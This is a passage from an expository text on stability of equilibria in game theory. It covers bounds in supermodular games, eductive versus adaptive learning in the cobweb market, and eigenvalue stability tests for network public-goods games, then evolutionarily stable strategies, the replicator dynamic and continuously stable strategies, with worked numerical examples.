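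The proof bounds play from above and below. The first upper bound has everyone at their highest action. Nobody can gain by going above their best reply to this state, because others can't go any higher, so these best replies form the next upper bound. Repeating this step gives a sequence of upper bounds that converges to the highest equilibrium. Lower bounds built the same way from the lowest actions rise to the lowest equilibrium. If there is only one equilibrium, both sequences converge to it and the game is dominance solvable.

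This can happen even where B is steep. If everyone in the social-interactions example has an incentive of 0.3 to choose +1, then B(m) = tanh(1.5m + 0.3). The slope reaches 1.5 at m = −0.2, so B isn't a contraction in m, but it has only one equilibrium, at about 0.936. Starting from −1, the floor rises slowly, to −0.83, −0.74 and −0.67, passes zero in the tenth round, and then climbs quickly to 0.936.

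Milgrom and Roberts show that the same two equilibria also bound long-run behaviour under many kinds of learning, including repeated best replies and Bayesian learning. If the two coincide, all of these processes converge to that equilibrium. But they can be so far apart that the bounds are useless. In the stag hunt, the upper bound is Stag and the lower bound is Hare, so players can't eliminate either by reasoning.

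The current state can further narrow the set of possible equilibria. Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, studies games with two actions, low and high, and asks which equilibria players can reach from a given state if they revise one at a time. Letting players move only down until no one else wants to, and then letting players move up, leads to the lowest of these equilibria. Reversing the order leads to the highest. Neary proves that best replies can only bring these two bounds closer together, even if several players revise at once. An equilibrium outside the bounds therefore stays out of reach unless something other than a best reply moves the players.

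In Neary's example, the order in which players happen to act can determine which equilibrium they reach. Six players are connected in a network, and each prefers the high action when more than 60% of their neighbours choose it. The game has four equilibria. From one starting state, play can reach three of them, including all-low and all-high. Three players want to revise in that state. If one of them, player 1, goes first and moves up, only the all-high equilibrium remains reachable. If player 6 goes first and moves down, play can no longer reach the all-high equilibrium.

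### The cobweb market: reasoning and learning

Economists have compared reasoning and learning most closely in the cobweb market. Farmers decide how much to plant before they know the price. If they expect a higher price they plant more, which lowers the price that actually results. With straight-line supply and demand,

p = μ + α · (expected p)

where μ is the price if farmers plant nothing, and α is minus the slope of supply divided by the absolute slope of demand. The equilibrium price, at which expectations are correct, is μ/(1 − α). The same equation with a positive α describes markets in which optimism raises the price.

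In *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, Guesnerie (1992) asked when farmers could work out the equilibrium price just by thinking about one another's plans. An equilibrium is eductively stable if it is the only outcome consistent with common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

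Let μ = 60 and α = −0.5. Nobody buys at a price above 60, so farmers know the price can't exceed 60. They therefore won't plant more than is worthwhile at 60, so the price can't fall below 30. Knowing this, they will plant at least as much as is worthwhile at 30, so the price can't exceed 45. The bounds are the same as in the Cournot duopoly, and they converge to 40. If α is −2, the equilibrium price is 20, but the same reasoning doesn't narrow the range. At an expected price of 60, farmers would plant enough to drive the price to zero, so every price from 0 to 60 remains possible. Guesnerie proved that this reasoning leads to the equilibrium in this market when supply is less responsive to price than demand is, that is, when α is between −1 and 0.

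Adaptive learners can reach an equilibrium that reasoning alone cannot. Suppose farmers see each season's price and move their forecast a fraction λ of the way towards it. Each season then multiplies the forecast error by 1 − λ(1 − α), the same factor as for partial adjustment towards a best reply. With α = −2 and λ = 0.25, the factor is 0.25. A forecast of 30 leads to a price of 0, and the next two forecasts are 22.5 and 20.6, approaching the equilibrium price of 20. According to *A Unified Model of Learning to Forecast* (Evans, Gibbs and McGough, 2022), the equilibrium is stable under a wide range of adaptive rules whenever α is below 1, whereas reasoning alone requires α to be between −1 and 1.

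The conditions differ because adaptive learners can take small steps, which prevent divergence when α is below −1 but not when it is above 1. Reasoning has no equivalent. A farmer who has established that the price can't exceed 60 must consider what happens if everyone plants for a price of 60, and can't use a lower bound just because the response to 60 would be too large.

Guesnerie showed that, given a common initial ceiling on the price, farmers can deduce the equilibrium if and only if adaptive learning that starts from the ceiling converges at every learning speed λ above 0 and up to 1. Bao and Duffy (2016), who compared deduction and adaptive learning in an experiment, point out that the two theories also differ in timing, since farmers who reason should reach equilibrium immediately.

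Guesnerie also found that reasoning is easier when some farmers can see what others have planted. If half the farmers plant first and the rest observe how much, the equilibrium can be eductively stable near the equilibrium price for α down to −2. The later group responds to a known quantity, so only half the supply has to be guessed.

In markets where supply and demand are curved, farmers may need a shared bound on the price to start from. A government could provide one by credibly promising to support the price above a floor. When there are several equilibria, such a bound can also affect which one people reach. In the social-interactions example with J = 1.5 and no incentive, reasoning from the full range of possible behaviour leaves every m between −0.859 and 0.859 possible. But if it is common knowledge that m is at least 0.1, reasoning raises the lower bound from 0.1 to 0.859, just as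 repeated best replies would raise m. The initial shared belief therefore selects the upper equilibrium, which people then reach by reasoning.

### How much the reasoning assumes

The main objection to this approach is that common knowledge of rationality is a very strong premise. In the duopoly, each firm expects its rival to produce at least 30 because it believes the rival expects it to produce no more than 60. A firm that doubts this has no reason to rule out producing more than 45. Guesnerie acknowledged that the premise goes well beyond individual rationality and called it "a strong form of collective rationality".

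The premise is less demanding when the slopes are small. With a slope of −0.5, four rounds of reasoning reduce the range to under a tenth of its original width, but with a slope of −0.9 it takes 22. Evans and colleagues report that people in experiments often reason only a few steps ahead. Long chains of reasoning are also common outside well-structured economic models. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (Alon, Rudov and Yariv, 2021) found that as the number of actions grows, the chance that a game with random payoffs is dominance solvable approaches zero, and the number of rounds needed to solve the solvable games rises rapidly.

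Eductive stability also doesn't guarantee convergence under every kind of learning. Hommes and Wagener (2009), in *Does eductive stability imply evolutionary stability?*, studied a cobweb market in which farmers switch between forecasting rules according to recent profits. They found that a stable two-period cycle can exist alongside the stable equilibrium, even though the equilibrium is eductively stable. Naimzada and Pireddu (2020), who added information costs to the model in *Eductive stability may not imply evolutionary stability*, describe the farmers as pessimistic, optimistic or unbiased. Farmers with common knowledge of rationality would reject the biased forecasts, but these farmers keep using them as long as the forecasts have recently been profitable.

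## How does stability thin out the equilibria of a network game?

When people interact only with their neighbours, a game can have a huge number of equilibria, and a stability test can remove many of them. The standard example is a local public good, which one person provides and the neighbours also enjoy. For instance, when a farmer experiments with a new seed, nearby farmers learn from it and have less reason to experiment themselves. *Public goods in networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2007) shows that every network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and others free ride. In many networks this is the only kind of equilibrium.

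### Four agents in a line

Each agent chooses an effort of zero or more and wants a total of 1, counting their own effort in full and each neighbour's effort at a rate δ between 0 and 1. The best reply is therefore

max(0, 1 − δ × neighbours' total effort)

If an agent is contributing, they reduce their contribution by δ for each extra unit a neighbour contributes, so the slope of their reply is −δ. Once the neighbours supply more than enough, the agent contributes nothing and the slope is 0.

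Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, work out the equilibria for four agents in a line. Agents 1 and 4, at the ends, have one neighbour each, and agents 2 and 3 have two. If δ is below about 0.618, there is one equilibrium, in which everyone contributes. If δ is between 0.618 and 1, there are three. With δ = 0.8 they are

- (0.86, 0.17, 0.17, 0.86)
- (1, 0, 0.56, 0.56)
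- (0.56, 0.56, 0, 1)

In the second equilibrium, agent 2's neighbours contribute a total of 1.56, which is worth 0.8 × 1.56 = 1.24 to agent 2. Agent 2 wants only 1, so it contributes nothing. Agent 1 gets no help from agent 2 and contributes the full unit, while agents 3 and 4 each contribute part of a unit. The third equilibrium is the mirror image of the second.

### The lowest-eigenvalue test

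To test an equilibrium, write the network among its contributors as a matrix, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for each unlinked pair. The matrix of reply slopes is −δ times this one. Under gradual adjustment an equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue of the reply slopes is below 1, and only the negative eigenvalues of the network can violate this. The lowest is the most demanding, so the equilibrium is stable if and only if

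δ < 1/|lowest eigenvalue of the network among contributors|

Agents who contribute nothing can be left out of the stability calculation because they still have more than they want after a small disturbance. The exception is an agent exactly on the verge of contributing, but Bramoullé and colleagues show that this can happen at only a finite number of values of δ.

| Equilibrium at δ = 0.8 | Linked contributors | Lowest eigenvalue | Stable if δ is below |
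| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.86, 0.17, 0.17, 0.86) | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | −1.618 | 0.618 |
| (1, 0, 0.56, 0.56) | 3 and 4 | −1 | 1 |
| (0.56, 0.56, 0, 1) | 1 and 2 | −1 | 1 |

The symmetric equilibrium is unstable against a disturbance that alternates along the line, in which agent 1 goes up by 0.010, agent 2 down by 0.016, agent 3 up by 0.016 and agent 4 down by 0.010. Agent 2's neighbours together now contribute 0.026 more, so agent 2 wants to be 0.021 below the equilibrium rather than 0.016. The other three also want to be about 1.29 times as far from the equilibrium as they are, so the gap grows. Agent 2 eventually stops contributing, and play settles at (1, 0, 0.56, 0.56). Reversing all the signs leads to the mirror image of this outcome.

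At (1, 0, 0.56, 0.56), the worst disturbance raises agent 3's action slightly above equilibrium and lowers agent 4's by the same amount. Their best replies are 0.8 times as far from equilibrium, so the disturbance dies out.

Stability therefore narrows three equilibria to two, but it can't rule out either of those. They are mirror images, and the line looks the same from either end, so no test that uses only the payoffs and the links can distinguish them. Agents 2 and 3 each want to be the free rider, and which of them succeeds depends on where play starts. If play starts from a symmetric state, gradual adjustment preserves the symmetry and leads to the unstable equilibrium.

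### Climbing a potential

This game also has a potential function, which makes it easier to see why some equilibria are stable. A potential function assigns a number to every state. If one agent changes their effort and nobody else does, the number changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. Bramoullé and colleagues use

φ = total effort − ½ × (sum of squared efforts) − δ × (sum, over all links, of the product of the two efforts)

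Strictly, φ is a potential for a game with quadratic payoffs and the same best replies as the public goods game. Equilibria and adjustment paths depend only on best replies, so φ works equally well for both games.

The slope of φ with respect to one agent's effort is 1 − δ × (neighbours' effort) − (own effort). For a contributor whose best reply is positive, this slope equals their best reply minus their current effort. Agents who move towards their best replies therefore raise φ, and under gradual adjustment φ rises until play reaches an equilibrium.

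The stable equilibria are exactly the strict local maxima of φ. Every other state near a strict local maximum has a lower φ, and play can only increase φ, so play that starts nearby returns to the equilibrium. Near a saddle point, some states have a higher φ than the equilibrium. Play that starts from one of these can't return, because φ would have to fall.

At any equilibrium of this game, φ equals half the total effort. In the line of four, it is 1.034 at the symmetric equilibrium and 1.056 at each of the other two. The symmetric equilibrium is a saddle point of φ, which falls if all four agents raise their efforts together and rises if they move in the alternating pattern. The other two are maxima with the same potential, so choosing the equilibrium with the highest potential wouldn't choose between these mirror images either.

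In *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, Bervoets and Faure (2018) use the link with total effort to test whether an equilibrium is a local maximum of φ. It is one if and only if the agents who contribute, along with any on the verge of contributing, cannot produce a larger total without giving some contributor more than they want. The symmetric equilibrium fails because its total is 2.07, and three of the same agents produce 2.11 at (1, 0, 0.56, 0.56).

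### Which equilibria survive

Bramoullé and colleagues prove that if δ is below 1/|lowest eigenvalue of the whole network|, the game has only one equilibrium, and it is stable. If δ is above this threshold, every stable equilibrium has at least one agent who contributes nothing. At least one stable equilibrium exists for almost every δ.

They also find that effort in a stable equilibrium is as concentrated as possible, in the sense that there is no other equilibrium in which only some of the same agents contribute. They criticise the habit of looking only at symmetric equilibria, which can be unstable even when all agents have identical payoffs and positions.

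The lowest eigenvalue depends on who is linked to whom as well as on the number of links. For example, two networks can each have six agents with three neighbours apiece. In the first, the agents form two groups of three, and each agent is linked to everyone in the other group and no one in their own. In the second, they form two triangles, and each agent is also linked to one agent in the other triangle. Both networks have a symmetric equilibrium in which everyone contributes 1/(1 + 3δ), or 0.45 when δ = 0.4. The lowest eigenvalues are −3 and −2, so this equilibrium is unstable in the first network and stable in the second.

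Suppose each agent in one group of the first network raises their action by 0.01. Each agent in the other group then cuts back by 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012, which makes the first group want to raise their actions further. In the triangles, some of the agents who respond to a disturbance are neighbours of one another, so part of the response cancels out.

Cournot's linear oligopoly is the case in which every firm is linked to every other and δ = 1/2. The lowest eigenvalue of such a network is −1 however many firms there are, so the threshold is 1. This is consistent with the earlier finding that gradual adjustment is stable for any number of firms.

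Stability can still leave many equilibria. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, show that if δ is between 0.618 and 1, the contributors in any stable equilibrium form separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. On a line, each group is a single agent or a pair. Their formula gives 45 stable equilibria for a line of 20 agents. The number grows by about 24% with each agent added and reaches roughly a billion for 100 agents.

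It is less clear what share of equilibria the test removes. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, report that a large proportion of equilibria were typically unstable in exploratory simulations, but say that little is known about how this proportion depends on the network.

### When equilibria form a continuum

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) studied the case δ = 1, in which a neighbour's effort is as good as one's own. An equilibrium is specialized if everyone contributes either 1 or nothing. No two contributors are then linked, and everyone else has at least one contributing neighbour. Bramoullé and Kranton found that an equilibrium is stable under simultaneous best replies only if it is specialized and every free rider has at least two contributing neighbours. Kundu and Pandey (2021) found that only specialized equilibria can be stable with several public goods too,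 and *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025) proved the same for networks in which links can run one way.

By this standard, many networks have no stable equilibrium. In the line of four with δ = 1, the state (1, 0, α, 1 − α) is an equilibrium for every α from 0 to 1, and so is its mirror image. The two families meet at (1, 0, 0, 1), so all the equilibria form one connected set.

No point in this set can be asymptotically stable. If play is at (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and agent 3 supplies 0.01 more while agent 4 supplies 0.01 less, they reach another equilibrium and have no reason to go back. But if agent 3 alone supplies 0.02 more, agents 3 and 4 together supply more than they want. Under gradual adjustment both cut back by 0.01, and play returns to the set at a different point, (1, 0, 0.51, 0.49).

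Bervoets and Faure therefore ask whether the whole set is attracting, meaning that play starting anywhere close to it converges to it. For δ = 1 they prove that a component of equilibria is attracting if and only if it contains at least one specialized equilibrium and all of its specialized equilibria meet a condition. The condition is that each contributor, together with those neighbours who have no other contributor to rely on, forms a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else.

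The reason is that φ rises by ε² if two unlinked neighbours each supply a small amount ε and the contributor cuts back by 2ε, so play can climb away from the equilibrium. For example, in a star network with one agent in the centre and three around it, if only the centre contributes and its effort slips to 0.98, each outer agent supplies 0.02. The centre then gets 0.06 from them and wants to cut back to 0.94. The equilibrium in which the three outer agents contribute is stable, because the centre gets three times as much as it wants. In the line of four, the groups contain at most two linked agents, so the whole continuum is attracting.

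At least one attracting component exists in every network. Bervoets and Faure counted them in all connected networks of up to ten agents, again with δ = 1:

| Agents | Networks | Networks with a continuum (at least) | Networks with exactly one attracting component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 4 (67%) | 5 (83%) |
| 6 | 112 | 93 (83%) | 91 (81%) |
| 8 | 11,117 | 10,646 (95.8%) | 8,321 (75%) |
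| 10 | 11,716,571 | 11,653,418 (99.5%) | 7,958,132 (68%) |

Continua of equilibria are the normal case among games with δ = 1. Economists often dismiss them as coincidences that a small change in the payoffs would remove, and changing δ from 1 to 0.99 does break up the continuum in the line of four. Stability seems quite selective, since about two thirds of the ten-agent networks have only one attracting component (last column). But when that component is a continuum, the test doesn't determine how the agents divide the effort.

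The attracting components are the same whether agents revise one at a time or all move together in steps that shrink towards zero. Large simultaneous steps can change which components attract. For example, if two linked agents start at (0.6, 0.3) and both jump to their best replies each time, they move to (0.7, 0.4), then back to (0.6, 0.3), and repeat this cycle forever.

### How long convergence takes

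Misiak and Dziubiński let one randomly chosen agent at a time jump to their best reply. They prove that the stability threshold is the same as under gradual adjustment. Near a stable equilibrium, the distance to it shrinks exponentially, but the rate falls towards zero as δ approaches the threshold. A round is as many moves as there are agents. For a linked pair, such as agents 3 and 4 in the line, reducing the distance to a hundredth of its starting value takes about 21 rounds when δ = 0.8 and about 460 when δ = 0.99.

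Play also leaves an unstable equilibrium slowly if δ is just above the threshold. In the line of four, under gradual adjustment, a small displacement from the symmetric equilibrium grows tenfold in about 8 units of time when δ = 0.8, but takes more than 700 when δ = 0.62. In Misiak and Dziubiński's simulations of a line of six with δ = 0.555, just above the threshold for that line, play moved so little near the unstable equilibrium that it met their criterion for having converged.

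Slow convergence can also end in a sudden change, which Misiak and Dziubiński call a reshuffle. With five agents in a line and δ = 0.99, the only equilibrium is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). Play may first approach a state in which the middle agent contributes nothing and each agent in the pairs on either side contributes about 0.5. While the pairs are still settling, the middle agent's two neighbours may together supply enough that it need not contribute. Once the pairs have almost settled, the neighbours' effort is worth only 0.995 to the middle agent, who starts to contribute and upsets both pairs. About 21% of 10,000 simulated runs on a line of five converged slowly. They also construct networks in which each reshuffle sets off another, for any chosen number of reshuffles.

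## What is an evolutionarily stable strategy, and is it dynamically stable?

The stability tests so far assume that players respond to what others do. Biologists needed a test for animals that inherit their behaviour instead of choosing it. Among such animals, a strategy spreads if those using it leave more offspring than the rest, and the disturbance is a small group of mutants that behave differently.

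### Two conditions and a barrier

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, wanted to explain why animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. In many snake species, for example, males wrestle without using their fangs. The usual explanation was that deadly fights would harm the species, but Maynard Smith and Price doubted that this was enough and looked for an advantage to the individual.

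Write u(x, y) for the payoff to strategy x against strategy y, measured in offspring. A strategy y is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other strategy x, either

- u(y, y) > u(x, y), or
- u(y, y) = u(x, y) and u(y, x) > u(x, x).

While invaders are rare, nearly every opponent plays y, so an invader x dies out if it does worse against y than y does. If x does equally well against y, the outcome depends on the occasional meetings with other invaders, and y must do better against x than x does. A strict equilibrium always meets the first condition. A mixed equilibrium must meet the second, because every action it uses earns the same against it.

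Both conditions come from one calculation. If invaders make up a share ε of the population, the incumbents' average payoff exceeds the invaders' by

(1 − ε)[u(y, y) − u(x, y)] + ε[u(y, x) − u(x, x)]

For small ε, the first bracket determines the sign unless it is zero, in which case the second does. So y is an ESS exactly when it beats every type of invader in small enough numbers. The invasion barrier is the population share at which the invaders stop losing. In the stag hunt, Stag players invading an all-Hare population earn 4ε against the incumbents' 3, so the barrier is 3/4. Hare players invading an all-Stag population earn 3 against 4(1 − ε), so the barrier is 1/4. Each barrier is also the size of that equilibrium's basin of attraction.

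When players meet in pairs and have finitely many actions, every ESS has a single barrier that works against all invaders. This can fail in larger groups. Milchtaich (2020), in *Static Stability in Games*, constructs a four-player game with an ESS that has no single barrier, contradicting two published results.

Maynard Smith and Price applied their idea to a simulated fight in which animals can injure each other. They compared five strategies and ran 2,000 contests for each pairing:

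- Hawk always attacks.
- Mouse never attacks, and flees if attacked.
- Bully attacks but backs down if the opponent keeps hitting back.
- Retaliator attacks only in response to an attack.
- Prober-Retaliator behaves like Retaliator but occasionally tries an attack.

Hawks average −19.5 against each other, while a Mouse among Hawks averages 19.5, so Hawk is not an ESS. Retaliators average 29.0 against each other, and no other strategy does better against them, so Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS. But Retaliator narrowly fails their definition. Mouse also earns 29.0 against Retaliator, and both earn 29.0 against Mouse, so neither condition holds and Mice could drift into the population. Once Mice exceed about 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliators replace Retaliators as the main type.

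Gale and Eaves pointed out in 1975 that the same contest has another, quite different ESS, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. Under the simulated payoffs, the mixture is about 58% Hawks. Both types then earn about 20.4, and the best invader, Mouse, earns 19.5. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, conclude that a species' ancestral behaviour determines which ESS it reaches. Evolutionary stability can therefore leave several candidates, as the slope test did. It can also leave none. Apart from ties, every two-action game has an ESS, but Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, reports that some three-action games do not.

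### Invading a Hawk–Dove population

In the Hawk–Dove game, Hawks escalate and Doves display. Suppose winning the prize adds 2 to an animal's payoff and losing a fight subtracts 4. Two Hawks each have an even chance of winning, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average.

| Own choice | Opponent plays Hawk | Opponent plays Dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If a share h of opponents play Hawk, Hawk earns 2 − 3h and Dove earns 1 − h. These are equal at h = 1/2, where both earn 0.5. Suppose every animal plays Hawk half the time, and a group of invaders arrives that makes up 10% of the new population:

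| Invaders | Hawk share overall | Hawk earns | Dove earns | Incumbents earn | Invaders earn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All play Hawk | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| All play Dove | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Either group makes its own action more common and therefore less profitable. In general, if the invaders play Hawk with probability p, the incumbents' payoff exceeds the invaders' by 2ε(p − 1/2)². This is positive whenever p differs from 1/2, whatever the group's size, so playing Hawk with probability 1/2 is an ESS and no invading group can succeed.

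Maynard Smith and Parker explain that a population can realise this ESS in two ways. Every animal might randomise, or half might always play Hawk and the other half Dove.

### The replicator dynamic

The definition of an ESS compares payoffs at one moment. To find out whether the population returns to its old state, we need a rule for how it changes. Taylor and Jonker (1978) supplied one by assuming that animals reproduce in proportion to their payoffs and that offspring behave like their parents.

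Let nᵢ be the number of animals playing action i, and let each produce offspring at the rate k + πᵢ, where πᵢ is the action's current payoff and k is a background rate that is the same for everyone. Then nᵢ grows at the proportional rate k + πᵢ, and the whole population grows at the rate k + π̄, where π̄ is the average payoff. The share xᵢ grows at the difference between these rates:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

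This is the replicator dynamic. Actions that earn more than average become more common, the background rate cancels out, and an action that nobody uses never appears. In the Hawk–Dove game it becomes

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h)

The Hawk share rises when it is below 1/2 and falls when it is above. Near 1/2, a displacement halves about every 1.4 units of time.

Taylor and Jonker proved that an ESS is stable under this dynamic if it meets a mild regularity condition. Hofbauer and colleagues (1979) proved the same result without that condition.

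The first is that for every state x close to an ESS y, y does better against x than x does against itself. Any such x is mostly y, with a small share of some other strategy z. Since z is a small invading group, y earns more than z in this population. The population's average payoff is a weighted average of what y and z earn, so y earns more than the average, or u(y, x) > u(x, x).

The second step is to find a quantity that always rises. Take the weighted sum of logarithms

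L(x) = y₁ log x₁ + y₂ log x₂ + …

over the actions that y uses. It is greatest when x = y. Under the replicator dynamic, log xᵢ changes at the rate πᵢ − π̄, so L changes at the rate u(y, x) − u(x, x), which the first step showed to be positive. The population therefore keeps climbing towards y, much as play climbed the potential function in the public goods game. In Hawk–Dove, L rises at the rate 2(h − 1/2)², which is zero only at the ESS.

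The proof needs continuous change. If generations are separate, Taylor and Jonker found, the population can overshoot an ESS and fail to settle there.

### A stable state that is not an ESS

The converse fails once there are three actions. Consider the game

| Own action | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

If a third of the population plays each action, all three actions earn 2/3, so this is an equilibrium, but it is not an ESS. Invaders who play action 1 do as well against incumbents as the incumbents do. Against each other the invaders earn 0, while an incumbent who meets an invader earns −4/3 on average. The invaders therefore earn more than the incumbents overall, however small their group is.

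The state is nevertheless asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic. The eigenvalues there are −1/3 ± 0.47i, and because their real part is negative, small displacements spiral inwards. Suppose 3% of the population are invaders who play action 1, which raises that action's share to 35.3%. Action 1 earns more than average at first, and its share climbs to about 36.0%. But the invasion hurts action 2 most, and action 1 earns its best payoff against action 2. As action 2 declines and action 3 gains slightly, action 1's payoff drops below the average and its share falls back towards a third.

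The ESS test assumes that incumbents keep the same mix of actions during an invasion. Under the replicator dynamic, the incumbents' mix also changes, and in this case that change defeats the invasion. So a state that fails the ESS test may still be stable under the replicator dynamic, although every ESS is stable.

### Who meets whom

So far every animal can meet every other. Suppose instead that there are two populations, say territory owners and intruders, and that each animal meets only members of the other population. If a share p of owners and a share q of intruders play Hawk, the replicator dynamic becomes

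- dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)
- dq/dt = q(1 − q)(1 − 2p)

The mixed equilibrium is still p = q = 1/2, but it is now unstable. If p starts at 0.51 and q at 0.49, owners face slightly fewer Hawks than at equilibrium, so Hawk gives them a higher payoff than Dove. Intruders face slightly more Hawks, so they do better with Dove. The gap between p and q grows, at first by about 65% per unit of time, until all owners play Hawk and all intruders play Dove. If intruders start with the higher share, the roles reverse. Both outcomes are strict equilibria and asymptotically stable. The population returns to half and half only if p and q start exactly equal.

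The reply slopes explain the change. Suppose smoothing the abrupt switch at the mixed equilibrium gives a steep reply slope of −s. With one population, the equilibrium is stable under gradual adjustment because the only slope, −s, is below 1. With two populations, the eigenvalues are −s and +s. The +s eigenvalue corresponds to a disturbance in which one population becomes more aggressive and the other less. This disturbance grows whenever s is above 1, but it can't occur in a single population. Experimenters have since compared the one-population and two-population arrangements in the laboratory.

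The same reversal happens in a single population if animals can recognise their role. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that half Hawk then stops being an ESS, and two conventions replace it: "escalate if you are the owner, retreat if you are not", and the opposite. Animals that follow the same convention never fight. Each animal gets 2 in one role and 0 in the other, so it averages 1 if it holds each role equally often. Against the first convention, an invader that ignores roles and plays Hawk half the time averages 1.5 as owner and −0.5 as intruder, or 0.5 overall.

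Both conventions can be ESSs even if ownership makes an animal stronger or the territory more valuable to it. This includes the "paradoxical" convention, in which the animal with less to gain wins. Maynard Smith and Parker studied a contest won by whichever animal is prepared to wait longer. They found that a population that began by ignoring roles would evolve towards the common-sense convention, so which convention evolves depends on where the population starts.

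In 1980 Reinhard Selten proved the general result that only strict equilibria are evolutionarily stable when contestants always have different, recognisable roles. If an equilibrium is not strict, some role has an alternative that does equally well. Invaders can use the alternative in that role and copy the incumbents in the other. Against incumbents, they earn exactly what incumbents earn. They also do no worse than incumbents against other invaders, because an invader using the alternative always faces an opponent who behaves like an incumbent. Neither ESS condition holds, so the invaders can drift in.

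Every mixed equilibrium fails this standard, so whether an equilibrium is an ESS can depend on how the game is described. The Hawk–Dove payoffs are the same in both cases, but the mixed equilibrium is the only ESS in the first and is not an ESS in the second.

### Strategies on a continuous scale

When a strategy is a number, such as a price or a level of effort, a population can be close to an equilibrium in two ways. A few members might behave very differently, or everyone might behave slightly differently. The ESS test covers only the first case.

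Suppose a player who chooses x while everyone else chooses y earns 3xy − x². If everyone plays 0, a deviator earns −x², so 0 is a strict equilibrium and an ESS. But the best reply to y is 1.5y, so if the whole population shifts to 0.1, players do better by moving to 0.15, further from the equilibrium.

An equilibrium x* is convergence stable if, whenever everyone plays some nearby x, a player can increase their payoff by moving slightly towards x* but not by moving slightly away from it. A continuously stable strategy (CSS), which Eshel and Motro introduced in 1981, is an ESS that is also convergence stable.

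In a smooth symmetric game, convergence stability means that the slope of the best-reply function is below 1. Here u₁ is the gain from raising one's own action slightly, u₁₁ is how that gain changes with one's own action, and u₁₂ is how it changes with everyone else's.

- At an equilibrium inside the range of actions, u₁ = 0.
- If everyone moves to x* + e, then u₁ becomes approximately (u₁₁ + u₁₂)e. A step back towards x* pays if this has the opposite sign to e, so convergence stability requires u₁₁ + u₁₂ < 0.
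- The best reply B(y) keeps u₁ at zero as y changes, so u₁₁B′ + u₁₂ = 0, which gives B′ = −u₁₂/u₁₁.
- Except in borderline cases, u₁₁ is negative at a best reply. Dividing u₁₁ + u₁₂ < 0 by u₁₁ therefore reverses the inequality and gives 1 − B′ > 0, or B′ < 1.

This is the same condition as for gradual adjustment towards the best reply, so a steep negative slope passes.

Convergence to a CSS may require small steps. Suppose firms with no costs compete in pairs, and a firm that charges x against a rival charging y sells 20 − 2x + 3y units. The equilibrium price is 20 and the best reply has slope 3/4, so 20 is a CSS. If every firm charges 24, each earns 1,056. A firm that drops its price to 23 earns 1,058, but one that drops straight to 20 earns only 1,040. Only prices between 22 and 24 earn more than 1,056 and can therefore invade.

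A neighbourhood invader strategy is one that can directly invade every nearby population. The condition is u₁₁ + 2u₁₂ < 0, or a reply slope below 1/2. Apaloo and colleagues found that only six of the eight combinations of three properties are possible: neighbourhood invasion, resistance to invasion, and convergence stability. In the smooth case, the sign of u₁₁ decides whether nearby mutants can invade x*, and the sign of u₁₁ + u₁₂ decides whether x* is convergence stable. Because u₁₁ + u₁₂ is the average of u₁₁ and u₁₁ + 2u₁₂, a strategy that passes both of the other tests must be convergence stable, and one that fails both cannot be.

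The replicator dynamic only changes the frequencies of strategies already in use, so it can't move the population in small steps if the intermediate strategies are missing. If some firms charge 20 and nearly all the others charge 24, those charging 20 die out. Louge (2010), in *On the Stability of CSS under the Replicator Dynamic*, showed that if the population initially includes every strategy in an interval around a CSS, the CSS is stable when best replies rise with others' actions, as they do in the pricing game. More generally, it is stable if the best reply to any nearby strategy is closer to the equilibrium than that strategy is, which a reply slope strictly between −1 and 1 guarantees. The proof shows that the outermost strategies are dominated and die out, then the next ones, and so on.

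Without that condition, a CSS can be unstable. Louge's example has payoffs (x − y)⁴ − 2x⁴ − 2y⁴ and an equilibrium at 0, where the reply slope is about −3.8. The equilibrium is both a CSS and a neighbourhood invader strategy. But if strategies are spread evenly from −ε to ε, someone playing 0 earns −ε⁴/5 while the population averages 4ε⁴/15. Players at each extreme earn so much against those at the other that strategies near 0 become less common.

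### Incentives or motion

The ESS and the CSS are both criteria for static stability, which depends only on the players' incentives near an equilibrium. Dynamic stability also depends on a law of motion that turns those incentives into changes in behaviour. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is statically stable because any displacement creates a force back toward the bottom, whatever path the marble then takes.

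Milchtaich proposes a single static test that covers both concepts. Let the players switch one at a time from an equilibrium y to a nearby alternative x, add up what each gains or loses by switching, and average over all the orders in which they could move. The equilibrium is stable if this average is negative for every nearby x. The test reduces to several familiar conditions:

- In symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions, it picks out exactly the ESSs.
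- In smooth one-dimensional symmetric games, it requires a reply slope below 1, apart from borderline cases.
- In games with a potential function, it picks out the strict local maxima of the potential.
- In finite games with distinct roles, it picks out the strict equilibria.

If the test covers all alternatives instead of only nearby ones, it can also choose between strict equilibria. When the hunters switch one at a time from all-Hare to all-Stag, the first loses 3 and the second gains 1, an average loss. When they switch the other way, the first loses 1 and the second gains 3, an average gain. Only all-Hare therefore passes the test. In symmetric two-action coordination games, the equilibrium that passes is always the risk-dominant one.

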